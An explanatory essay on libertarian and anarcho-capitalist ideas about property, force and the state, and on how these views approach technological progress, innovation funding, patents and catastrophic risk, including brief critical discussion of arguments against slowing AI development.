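# Libertarian and anarcho-capitalist views on technological progress and the governance of advanced technology

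## What do libertarians and anarcho-capitalists believe?

Libertarianism is the view that people may use force only against those who first use or threaten it against persons or their property. Libertarians conclude that government should be very small or should not exist. Anarcho-capitalism is the form of libertarianism that would abolish the state and have competing private firms supply law, courts and defence. The modern movement took shape after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, liberals who disliked the growing role of Western governments in the economy began to call themselves libertarians or classical liberals to distinguish themselves from liberals who welcomed it. "Libertarian" here means this free-market tradition. Left-wing anarchists also use the word, and were the first to use it politically, in nineteenth-century France.

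### Self-ownership, property and force

Libertarian arguments usually begin with self-ownership, the claim that each person has full rights of control over his or her own body, much as an owner has over a car. The owner may use the car, keep others from using it, rent it out, and demand compensation from anyone who uses it without permission. A punch in the street is an assault even if it does no more damage than a punch in a boxing ring, because the person hit never agreed to it. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1989) concludes that everyone has a right "to go to hell in his own fashion", and so opposes drug laws and compulsory seat belts.

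Self-ownership also rules out any legal duty to help other people, though libertarians don't object to voluntary charity. Enforcing such a duty means threatening people with force, and on this view no one has the right to command another person's body. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who made academic philosophers take libertarianism seriously, used similar reasoning to argue that taxing earnings to redistribute them is morally on a par with forced labour.

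Murray Rothbard, an American economist who systematized libertarian theory, defended self-ownership in *The Ethics of Liberty* by eliminating the alternatives. If people do not own themselves, he reasoned, then either one group owns another or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else. One group owning another is slavery. Under equal shares, nobody could act without the consent of the whole world, and the human race would die out. The philosopher George Mavrodes objected that Rothbard had missed another possibility, that nobody owns anybody. Rothbard answered that ownership just means control, so in that case too nobody could do anything.

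A person can have the right to move his or her own limbs without having every right that goes with owning a car, such as the right to keep all the income it earns. Some philosophers separate these rights, holding that each person controls his or her own body and labour but that society may tax the proceeds. Most libertarians reject this separation, and much of their politics depends on rejecting it.

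The theory also has to explain how people come to own things outside their bodies. Libertarians usually answer with homesteading, which means that the first person to use an unowned thing becomes its owner. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people make a thing theirs by mixing their labour with it. Someone who gathers acorns in a wild wood owns them, without needing everyone else's permission. Rothbard applied this idea to land, so whoever first clears and farms a field owns it. Arriving first does not give someone ownership of land they haven't used. If Robinson Crusoe farms one corner of his island and claims the rest, Friday may still settle the rest, and Crusoe becomes the aggressor if he tries to drive Friday off.

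The account of how people come to own unowned natural resources is probably the weakest part of the theory, and libertarians were among the first to say so. Nozick pointed out that if he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, he loses the juice and does not gain the sea. Friedman has found no convincing reason why one person's declaring that land is his should end everyone else's right to walk on it. He argues that the problem matters little, because owners receive at most about a twentieth of national income from resources that human effort did not produce. Left-libertarians, who accept self-ownership but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way, conclude that landowners owe the rest of humanity a payment for their land.

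Libertarians believe that people may give away or trade what they own, and that they fully own whatever they get in return. In *Chapter 2* of his manifesto *For a New Liberty*, available online from the Mises Institute, Rothbard imagines a farmer who trades wheat for a neighbour's fish and pays another neighbour in produce to teach his children. Everyone involved has agreed, so no outsider has grounds to interfere. Libertarians therefore judge a distribution of wealth by how it came about, and consider it just, however unequal, if nobody stole or cheated along the way.

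The non-aggression principle unites these beliefs. It holds that nobody may initiate force, or threaten to, against another's person or justly held property. The blog Bet On It compares it to the rule children learn early that the kid who punches first is in the wrong. The critic judgesabo, in *No One Believes in the Non-Aggression Principle*, names Rothbard and the novelist Ayn Rand as its most famous proponents. Libertarians are distinctive in applying this rule to governments too. Rothbard thought a tax collector was a robber, just as a private citizen would be if he demanded a share of his neighbours' income on pain of imprisonment. He called conscription slavery for the same reason.

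The non-aggression principle depends on a theory of property, as another of Rothbard's examples shows. Suppose a man seizes a watch that someone else is carrying. He may be stealing it, or he may be taking back a watch that the other man stole from him last week. We cannot tell which of them is the aggressor until we know who owned the watch. So an appeal to non-aggression will not settle a disagreement about who rightly owns something or what owning it includes.

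### Externalities and public goods

Critics of libertarianism rely heavily on two ideas from economics. One is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to the activity causing it. For example, when soot from a factory chimney settles on the neighbours' washing, the neighbours bear part of the cost of a bargain between the factory's owner and its customers.

Externalities such as pollution are awkward for anyone who bases rights on self-ownership. If every unwanted physical intrusion counts as aggression, even a speck of soot, then nobody may light a fire or drive a car. Exempting small intrusions requires a threshold, which the idea of self-ownership alone does not provide. The philosopher Eric Mack replies that rights must leave people some "elbow room", since a right against every speck would destroy the freedom to act that self-ownership is meant to protect.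 English and American common law has long treated minor nuisances in much the same way. Mack's reply is sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if other values decide how far self-ownership reaches, then self-ownership is no longer the foundation. The same difficulty arises with activities that only might hurt someone, which Nozick discussed in a chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk.

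A public good is something people can enjoy without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence is the standard example. An army that keeps out invaders protects all households, whether or not they paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. Economists call this free riding, and if enough people do it, there isn't enough money to raise an army.

Friedman, an anarchist himself, took the example to its extreme by imagining a war so deadly that no self-interested person would enlist even at a very high wage, with too few patriots and adventurers to win it. Each potential recruit reasons that if everyone else fights, he can stay safely at home, and if nobody else fights, joining up will only get him killed. So they all stay at home, even though all of them would be better off if all of them fought. Friedman opposed the draft in the America he lived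 in, but he conceded that in this imaginary war he would rather see his own government enslave everyone temporarily than see a conqueror do it permanently. *Anarcho-Capitalist Threads in Modern Libertarianism* (Hall, 1990), a largely sympathetic study of Rothbard, also identifies defence as the weak point, because Rothbard underestimated how many people would free-ride on a privately funded one.

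### How much state?

Libertarians and people with similar views fall into three camps according to what they would leave to government. Classical liberals favour markets and limited government but allow some public goods and some regulation. The leading example is the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that a government may force people to pay for basic police services. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* calls this position problematic within libertarian theory, since libertarians generally deny that receiving a benefit obliges anyone to pay for it. Milton Friedman, David Friedman's father, accepted a role for government in education, welfare, competition law and money, and in dealing with externalities, which he called "neighborhood effects". Rothbard complained that these exceptions left almost nothing of the principle.

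Minarchists would keep a state limited to police, courts and defence. Rand held this view, and Nozick (1974) made the best-known case for it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. It must not force some citizens to help others or restrict people's activities for their own good.

Anarcho-capitalists, among them Rothbard, David Friedman and the German-born economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, would abolish the state and have people buy the enforcement of their rights from private firms known as protection agencies. Their case against the minarchists rests on Rothbard's definition of a state, which Hoppe sets out in an introduction to the book. Under this definition, a state is an organisation that lives by taxation, or holds a compulsory monopoly of force and final decision over a territory, or (nearly always)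 both. They argue that taxation takes property from people who have not agreed to hand it over, and that a compulsory monopoly means using force against rival firms that have attacked nobody. Both objections still apply to a government reduced to a police force and some courts.

Nozick spent the first part of his book answering the charge. He argued that a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without anyone planning it, through steps that need not violate anyone's rights. Anarchists reply that even if one protection firm came to dominate a territory, it would have no right to shut down an honest competitor.

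### Rights or consequences?

A second division, over how to justify liberty, cuts across the three camps. Rothbard and Nozick argue from rights, holding that coercing peaceful people is wrong whatever good might come of it. David Friedman and Hayek argue mainly from consequences, holding that free societies make better use of what people know and that people live better in them. Rothbard and Friedman would therefore both abolish the state, but for different reasons. Rothbard also believed that free markets had brought about industrial civilisation, but he called this a "fortunate utilitarian result" and did not base his argument on it.

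Rothbard thought that nobody could trust utilitarians to defend rights consistently. He imagined a society that takes redheads for agents of the Devil and executes the few it finds, to the great satisfaction of everyone else. Someone who adds up satisfactions might have to approve, while a believer in natural rights would condemn the killings whatever the total. The example counts against a crude utilitarianism, which judges each act by the total happiness it produces. It less clearly counts against Hayek, who was concerned with general rules and how they work over time, or Friedman, who counts liberty as a value in its own right alongside happiness.

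Friedman objects that rights alone leave too much undecided. If a court is 98 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty, punishing him carries a 2 per cent chance of violating an innocent man's rights. Rights don't settle how sure the court must be, or how much a thief should pay back. If he only has to return what he took, theft is profitable on average, because he keeps the loot whenever he gets away with it. A libertarian audience once told Friedman that the right amount was exactly twice the sum stolen, but nobody has yet given him a reason for that figure.

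The two approaches differ most sharply over a tax that would prevent a disaster, such as a tax to pay for deflecting an asteroid that may hit the Earth. The defence would be a public good, and voluntary funding looks unpromising. The Washington Free Beacon's *One Thing the Federal Government SHOULD Be Wasting Money On* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who gave money to a crowdfunding campaign for planetary defence even though he expected it to fail because too many people would free-ride.

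Someone who judges a tax for asteroid defence by its consequences will compare its costs and benefits. The magazine Reason reports a rough calculation by the American judge Richard Posner. He assumed that an average American would pay $70 a year to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The yearly risk from asteroids is about a twentieth of that, which makes asteroid defence worth around $3.50 per person, or roughly $1 billion a year for a country of 280 million. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on finding and tracking asteroids, so on these figures the tax is well worth paying.

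On Rothbard's principles, a tax to fund asteroid defense is robbery, like any other tax. The legal scholar Sasha Volokh also opposed such a tax, on milder grounds, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011). Volokh accepts taxes for police, courts and the military because they violate people's rights a little to protect those rights a great deal. But an asteroid, like lightning or a falling tree, violates nobody's rights, so he thinks a tax to stop it lacks that justification. He would accept the tax if news of the impact were going to set off looting, since looters do violate rights, but not if the public knew nothing. He offered this argument tentatively, admitted that it made him uncomfortable, and said he was open to persuasion.

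Two decades earlier, Friedman had posed a starker version of the choice, in which the only way to save everyone on Earth is to steal a hundred-dollar piece of equipment from its rightful owner. "I steal", he wrote. Other libertarians had tried to avoid the dilemma by saying that the owner would surely consent, so Friedman made the owner old, tired of living and not very fond of other people. He also considered and rejected a rule close to Volokh's, that we should do whatever minimises total coercion. Under that rule he could steal your hundred-dollar rifle to stop a thief from taking two hundred dollars from him, which still seemed wrong to him. The rule also gives no reason to stop the asteroid, because after the impact nobody would be left to coerce anyone. He concluded that most libertarians, whatever they may say, value individual rights very highly but not infinitely.

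Nozick may have been closer to this view than his reputation suggests. He left open whether rights might give way to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A believer in rights who accepts that exception can consistently support the asteroid tax, but then has to say how terrible and how likely a disaster must be for the exception to apply, which Nozick did not do.

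## Why do they expect free markets to produce technological progress?

Libertarians expect free people to invent more than any government could plan for, and to find better uses for their inventions. Most of the theory behind this expectation comes from the Austrian school of economics, which began in Vienna in the nineteenth century. Hayek belonged to this school, and his part of the argument concerns what people know.

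### Scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever knows every want and every resource in a society. Each person has a small piece of this knowledge, and some of the pieces contradict each other. He objected that economists often write as if somebody already knew it all and only had to work out the best match between wants and resources. He was writing during a long dispute over whether socialist planners could manage without market prices, but his argument applies to any central authority.

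Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much of the knowledge an economy depends on is more ordinary. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of a machine that isn't fully used. A central office can't gather such facts as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

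People on the spot also need some information about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought that prices supply it. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for it. Its price rises, and manufacturers who use tin don't need to know why. They use less of it or switch to a substitute, which raises the substitute's price, so people who use the substitute start using less of it too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarce.

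Nobody designed the price system. Hayek thought people had stumbled upon it, as they had stumbled upon language, and would admire it more if somebody had invented it. Libertarians use the term spontaneous order for a pattern like this, which arises from many people's choices without a designer. Hayek did not think the system worked perfectly, and he noted that it works less well when prices are slow to change.

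### Freedom for people nobody can pick out

The tin example is about making good use of things people already know how to make. Hayek discussed how new things arise in *The Constitution of Liberty*, part of which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted in *The Case for Freedom* (1960). He wrote that there would be little case for liberty if we knew everything, including what we would want in the future. In his view, we need liberty because we rarely know which of us knows best. An invention depends on a person with particular skills encountering particular circumstances. Nobody can arrange this in advance, but a society can make it more likely by leaving many people free to try things.

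This defence of freedom is unusual because it hardly depends on how many people want to use the freedom. Hayek thought that a freedom used by "only one man in a million" might matter more to society than any freedom that everybody uses, because everyone else benefits from what that person discovers. Nobody can tell beforehand who that person will be, so everyone must have the freedom, including people who will waste or abuse it.

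Hayek asked his readers to imagine a society that forbids every experiment that looks wasteful given the best current knowledge. Its people might eventually be able to predict the result of everything they did, but by then they would have stopped learning. He objected to giving any organisation the exclusive right to experiment, but not to large organisations themselves. He also thought that new ideas often come from people using new tools in their ordinary work, and that intellectuals therefore overrate freedom of research compared with the freedom to do things. Rothbard went further and wanted the state out of science too.

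Hayek wrote that all this involved "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority", but with a high probability of a net gain. Econlib (2017) highlights an endnote in which Hayek quotes the physicist John Wheeler: "Our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible."

### Profit, loss and the alert entrepreneur

If everyone is free to try things, most of what they try will be bad, and a society needs a way to drop the bad ideas before they use up its resources. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought profit and loss did this, and explained how in his 1951 essay *Profit and Loss*. Suppose an entrepreneur believes people will pay $100 for a new kind of lamp, while everyone else expects it to sell for $60. She can hire workers and buy materials at prices that reflect the lower estimate. She keeps the difference if she is right, but if she is wrong she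 loses her own money or her backers' and has less to spend on her next idea. There would be no profit or loss if everyone foresaw the future correctly.

Mises compared this to an election that customers hold every day. An entrepreneur who served them well last year can lose his position this year, and so can his heirs. Mises also insisted that entrepreneurs and inventors do different jobs. Engineers know how to build far more things than a society has the resources for, so the entrepreneur has to choose the ones that customers want most at the price. Even a well-designed machine wastes resources if it costs more than it is worth to anyone. Mises believed that newcomers with good ideas would always find capital in a free market, which seems too optimistic, since by his own account investors often back the wrong project.

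Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, studied how entrepreneurs notice opportunities. In the simplest case, an entrepreneur notices that the same good sells at two prices in different parts of a market, and closes the gap by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, distinguished this from deliberate search, because a person who searches already knows roughly what is missing, while an alert entrepreneur notices an opportunity that nobody had suspected. He saw launching a new product as the same thing spread over time, where the gap is between what the materials and labour cost today and what the product will sell for later.

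### Schumpeter's innovator

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter thought innovators disrupt a settled market, whereas Kirzner thought they correct mistakes in it. Schumpeter argued that new products, methods and forms of organisation keep destroying old industries and creating others, a process he called "creative destruction". *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (McCraw 2008) reprints the passages in which he argues that people should judge capitalism over decades. He thought an economy that makes the best possible use of its resources at every moment may still end up poorer than one that never does, because some of the waste may be necessary for faster growth.

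Kirzner (1999), in *Creativity and/or Alertness*, conceded that carmakers ruined people who had built their lives around horse-drawn carriages. But he argued that the carriage industry was in trouble before the first car appeared, because the means of providing better transport already existed. Investors who put money into carriages had therefore already made a mistake, and the carmakers merely revealed it.

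The comparison depends on hindsight. A doctor can detect the heart condition while the patient has it, but nobody in 1890 could have discovered the car by examining the carriage trade. By Kirzner's standard, every industry is always in error, because somebody will eventually invent something better. He acknowledged this, and that economists don't normally use "disequilibrium" so broadly. His more modest point holds up better. Innovators are usually responding to a profit opportunity that existing producers have left open, so their arrival is less random than Schumpeter made it seem.

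Libertarians have more reason to worry about Schumpeter's view of large firms. He observed that the hours of work needed to buy the goods in an ordinary worker's budget had fallen at least as fast after big business took over American manufacturing as before, and he suspected that big business deserved much of the credit. McCraw warns against concluding that Schumpeter simply preferred large firms, since he cared about innovation, not size. But Schumpeter expected trained specialists in large organisations to turn innovation into a routine. He thought the entrepreneur would then become as obsolete as the heroic general, and a socialist state could run the laboratories just as well.

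Langlois (2026), an economist who has studied Schumpeter for decades, thinks this prediction was wrong. Corporate laboratories have produced many important ideas but, by his reckoning, only a few innovations, because science can't replace the local knowledge Hayek described, of what customers might want and which technologies could be combined in new ways. Schumpeter did have a good example in epidemics, though. For centuries people let the sick mix with the healthy and failed to learn about infection from the results. Langlois replies that Schumpeter generalised too far from cases like this one, but it still shows that trial and error can fail for generations when causes are hard to see.

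### An example: the American car

The early car industry illustrates this process. In 1900, a national board of transport experts might reasonably have backed steam or electric cars over petrol ones. Of the 4,192 cars made in the United States that year, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol, according to census figures reported in Gizmodo's *About 40% of American-made cars in 1900 were steam-powered*. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* reports that the best-selling car from 1899 to 1901 was a steamer, the Locomobile, and that an electric car won a commendation for safety, quietness and ease of control at America's first car race in 1895.

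Nobody had to choose for the whole country. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) traced every firm that made cars for sale in the United States from 1895 to 1966. Sixty-nine firms entered in the first six years and 82 in 1907 alone, and by 1909 there were 272 in business.

Private investors paid for the mistakes. Henry Ford's first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, started in 1899 with $15,000 of paid-up capital, according to History Today's *Henry Ford's First Car Firm is Founded*. It made 20 vehicles before it closed, and Automotive History's *Henry Ford starts his first car business* records that the investors got nothing back. Ford then left a second company, which became Cadillac. By the Ford company's own account, he found several investors for a third attempt in 1903, and five years later that firm brought out the Model T.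 To try again, Ford had to persuade a few investors rather than a government ministry.

Most of the other firms failed, and some of the survivors copied the winners. *Steam Cars*, from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan, mentions a steam-car company that lasted only from 1900 to 1902. Locomobile began making petrol cars in 1902 and gave up steam two years later. Know-how also spread when people changed jobs. Klepper attributes Detroit's dominance to four successful early firms there, whose employees left to found many others. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, counts more broadly than Klepper and finds more than 1,500 entrants in thirty years. Only 44 firms were left in 1927, and nearly all made petrol cars.

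The industry's early history fits the theory very well, but its later history fits less well, because only nine firms remained by 1941. Klepper attributes the decline to the advantages of size. A method that cuts the cost of a car by $10 saves $1 million a year for a firm that makes 100,000 cars but only $10,000 for a firm that makes 1,000, so the biggest firms had the most reason to spend money on better methods. After 1930 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80 per cent of the country's cars, and only 15 new firms entered between 1923 and 1966. This would not have surprised Schumpeter, but it should trouble anyone who relies on new firms to keep competitive pressure on established ones.

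The choice of petrol also raises the problem of externalities, which can steer invention in the wrong direction even when every buyer and seller chooses sensibly. The makers of one steam car advertised its quiet running and minimal exhaust, and petrol cars had neither advantage. But buyers had only limited reason to care about exhaust, because most of it was breathed by other people, who had no vote in Mises's daily election.

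### Permission and precaution

Hayek's argument leads fairly directly to a policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this "permissionless innovation", which is also the title of his 2014 book. He would make exceptions, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to forbid something.

Thierer contrasts this policy with the precautionary principle, whose versions vary greatly in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists and activists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

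Hayek's reasoning is a strong objection to the Wingspread version. People often learn whether something is safe by using it, so proof beforehand may be impossible. Ford could not have shown in 1899 what cars would do to cities. The reasoning is a much weaker objection to the Rio version, which leaves most inventions alone and means only that governments should not wait for certainty before acting when the damage might be permanent. Libertarians who attack "the precautionary principle" usually mean the Wingspread version.

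Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, turned the dispute into a general theory of politics in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She divides people into dynamists, who welcome an open-ended future that nobody controls, and advocates of stasis. Advocates of stasis include reactionaries, who want to restore the past, and technocrats, who want to manage what comes next, so people on the left and the right can become allies. Postrel favours simple, general rules that leave people free to experiment. Her division helps explain some odd alliances, but it sorts people by temperament when much depends on the technology. Somebody can consistently oppose licences for software and want strict ones for laboratories that handle smallpox.

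Thierer now applies the argument to AI. In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal in September 2026, he objects to moratoria and to licensing modeled on drug approval. He thinks the experts running such schemes would be claiming knowledge they cannot have.

### When nobody survives the error

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. Ford's first investors lost their money, and the industry carried on without them. The physicist Michael Nielsen asks what happens if a single failure can do catastrophic damage to everyone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do such damage. An easily made pandemic would be one example.

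If such recipes exist, Hayek's argument about the one person in a million can be reversed. One in a million of the world's population is about 8,000 people. Tolerating them all for the sake of the few who discover something valuable makes sense when the worst any of them can do is lose money or blow up a shed. But the freedom that hardly anybody will use becomes the most dangerous one if any of those 8,000 people could start a plague.

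Nielsen admits that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. In his opinion, people will probably find one if science continues under present institutions. He notes that this is hard to prove because a convincing description of such a recipe would itself be dangerous to publish. His evidence is mostly that people have badly misjudged what is physically possible. Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, assured colleagues that the atomic bomb would never go off. More recently, researchers made the mousepox virus far deadlier by accident. These examples undermine any confidence that recipes for ruin are impossible, though they don't show that such recipes are likely.

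Slowing everything down might not help either. Nielsen notes that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on which defences people have already developed, and faster research might produce the defence first. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "for progress there is no cure" and put his hopes in a long series of small, correct decisions. Relying on many small decisions is closer to Hayek than to central planning, though some of those decisions might be prohibitions.

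Libertarians reply that people also die because of delays. If a new treatment would save 10,000 people a year, two extra years of testing would lead to 20,000 deaths. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that officials are biased towards delay, because newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug but not on the people who died waiting for a good one.

This argument is sound for drugs, where either kind of mistake does limited harm, but it is less decisive when one of the mistakes could kill everyone. If a technology would save a million lives a year but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion of us, the expected loss would be eight million lives. A year's delay that removed the danger would therefore save far more lives on average than the million lost by waiting. If the delay removed only a tenth of the danger, it would save 800,000 lives on average, fewer than the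 million lost. So people who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about waiting, because they expect the extra time to achieve different things. Anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will accept a much longer delay.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known recent statement of these ideas is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a venture capital firm that makes its money by investing in technology companies, restates much of the economics above as a creed, with dozens of paragraphs beginning "We believe". He cites Hayek on knowledge and calls the market a "discovery machine". He borrows David Friedman's observation that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. Like Mises, he says that sellers who disappoint their customers must learn or leave the market.

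Andreessen's manifesto makes far stronger claims than its sources do. Hayek thought a net gain was probable but warned of relapse. Andreessen writes that markets and innovation together spiral "continuously upward", and that more technology can solve any material problem. Fortune (2023) noted that he did not mention centuries of market crashes. He also claims that markets prevent monopolies, but the history of the car industry gives little support for this.

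Andreessen's main addition is accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". This is hard to reconcile with Hayek's defence of progress that nobody directs. Andreessen even endorses President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, even though he opposes central planning. He is also not a strict libertarian, since he welcomes markets partly because they generate the wealth to pay for welfare programmes, basic research and national defence.

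He does little to answer the worry about fatal errors, and he lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the bad ideas he calls enemies. He argues forcefully against delay, writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Libertarian principles support only part of this argument. A government that bans a life-saving technology uses force against the people who would have built or bought it, so a libertarian can hold it responsible for the deaths. But a company that slows its own work forces nobody. On the libertarian view, it has no duty to rescue strangers and may do as it likes with its own computers.

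The manifesto also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, with the rest going to others. Andreessen takes this as proof that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. Many economists would instead conclude that a free market may give inventors too little reason to innovate, because they keep so little of what their work is worth.

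## Does invention need public money or patents?

The standard argument that free markets produce too little invention comes from Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, American economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of the US Air Force. Nelson argued in 1959 that markets produce too little basic science, and Arrow extended the argument to invention in general in 1962. Governments usually respond by paying for research and granting patents, both of which Rothbard opposed.

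### The argument from copying

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats an invention as information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Suppose a firm spends $1 million finding a cheaper way to make steel, and a rival copies the method for $50,000. The rival has less to recover, so it can charge less. The first firm therefore keeps only part of what its discovery is worth, and firms that expect this will turn down some research whose benefit to society would have exceeded its cost.

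The firm could try to sell the method instead, but Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. Research is also risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because an inventor with such a policy would have much less reason to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects at once.

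Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because people use its results mainly to do more research. If one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, and this prompts another to test similar metals, the second in principle owes the first something for the discovery. So does anyone who builds on the second inventor's work. No patent office could trace all these debts. A company could keep its findings secret, but then other researchers would waste effort rediscovering them. Arrow concluded that prices can't fully replace the open exchange of findings in research, which limits Hayek's argument that prices convey most of the information people need.

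Arrow thought competition gave more incentive to invent than monopoly did. If competing firms sell 100 tools at their cost of $10 each, an outsider who finds a way to make the tools for $9 can charge the firms a royalty of about $1 per tool and earn about $100. A monopolist would charge more and sell fewer tools, perhaps 60 even after the cost fell, so the same discovery would be worth less than $60 to it. This assumes that nobody can use the method without paying. Arrow granted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of a discovery, which is the best argument on Schumpeter's side.

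Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create seems to confirm Arrow's fears. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), Nordhaus inferred this figure from a model of American profits and productivity between 1948 and 2001. In the model, innovators capture about 7 per cent of the gain in the first year, and imitators and better products then erode their profits by 20 per cent a year. The share varies widely between innovations. Drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the value of a new drug, whereas better weather forecasts mostly benefit the public.

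*What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, took the estimate as good news for the public, much as Andreessen did. The public does get a bargain on existing inventions, but Arrow was worried about the ones that don't get made. An inventor who expects to keep 2 per cent of an invention's value to the public will spend $1 million on one worth $100 million, because it earns the inventor $2 million. The same inventor won't spend $1 million on one worth $30 million, because it would earn only $600,000, and the public loses a net gain of $29 million. Nordhaus's figure doesn't measure how many inventions are like the second one.

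### Rothbard on science and government

Rothbard wrote *Science, Technology, and Government* in 1959, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had shown the superiority of planned science. The Mises Institute published the monograph in 2015. In a passage David Gordon quotes in the preface, Rothbard pointed out that more scientists and research mean fewer people and resources for everything else. Someone therefore has to decide how much research is enough, and he thought only market prices could guide that decision. He made an exception for military research, which he thought the government should buy from private firms like any other customer.

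Rothbard then disputed the claim that America had too few scientists. If employers wanted more engineers than they could find, he reasoned, they would bid up engineers' pay. He cited a 1957 study by the economists David Blank and George Stigler, who found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, dentists, lawyers and even clergymen. He added that subsidies for science students would make matters worse, because more graduates would push salaries down and drive people out of the field.

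This is good evidence that employers could find the engineers they wanted, but it doesn't address Arrow's argument that employers want too few. A company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries will hire fewer researchers than society could use, and since it isn't trying to hire the others, the shortfall won't raise salaries.

Rothbard's other main evidence came from *The Sources of Invention* (1958), in which John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman studied 61 important twentieth-century inventions. They credited more than half to individuals who chose their own direction and had little money. Many of the inventors Rothbard mentions were outsiders, such as the undertaker who invented automatic telephone dialling and the two musicians who invented Kodachrome film. Large companies often dismissed new ideas. Established makers of aircraft engines scoffed at the jet engine, and British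 and American chemical firms almost refused to help develop penicillin. Rothbard expected a government department to be worse, since it has no competitors and can't make a loss.

These examples support having many independent sources of research, but they don't show that the market paid for all of it. The list of individual inventions includes penicillin, insulin and the cyclotron (an early particle accelerator), which were all developed at least partly in university laboratories. The list also leaves out atomic energy. Rothbard replied that foundations and universities had paid for nearly all atomic research up to the end of 1940, and that the bomb project was a very wasteful way to develop peaceful technology.

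One of Rothbard's examples counts against his argument. He quoted the zoologist John Baker, who traced a treatment for prostate cancer to work by people who weren't studying cancer, including research on the seasonal cycle of the hedgehog. Baker asked what central planner would have funded that. Probably none would, but it is just as hard to imagine a drug company paying for it. The hedgehog research is a good example of what Arrow meant by basic research, since its value depended on later discoveries by other people.

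Reimers (2016), in *A Review of Science, Technology & Government*, agrees with most of Rothbard's case but concedes that research has become so expensive in several fields that the genius in a private laboratory is an outdated picture. Arrow thought that individual talent mattered more than the firm, and he wanted governments to give contracts to individuals as well as companies. He could therefore have agreed with Rothbard about who makes discoveries and still disagreed with him about public funding.

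### Is copying really cheap?

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, has attacked Arrow's first premise. In *The Case against Public Science*, the lead essay in a 2013 Cato Unbound debate hosted by the libertarian Cato Institute, he cited the economist Edwin Mansfield's study of 48 products that companies in New England had copied during the 1970s. Mansfield found that copying a product cost on average 65 per cent as much as inventing it and took 70 per cent as long. Much technical knowledge is also hard to write down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of a new type of laser in 1971, he found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. The people who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one working.

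Kealey concluded that companies have good reasons to pay for science themselves, because they must do research to understand other people's research and they often trade what they learn. In one survey of 11 American steel companies, 10 regularly swapped technical secrets with rivals. Mansfield had put the cost of copying at 65 per cent of the cost of the original innovation. Kealey counted the remaining 35 per cent as the cost of maintaining the skills that copying requires, which brought his estimate of the true cost to 100 per cent.

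Mansfield's finding is a serious correction to any theory in which copying is free, but the last step of Kealey's argument fails. Kealey gives no measurement for the 35 per cent, which is just the amount needed to reach 100. Even if copiers did bear the full cost, they would be paying their own staff rather than the inventor, who would still lose customers to them. The average is also a poor guide to industries where copying is unusually cheap, such as generic drugs, where the copier doesn't have to repeat the original company's search for a molecule that works.

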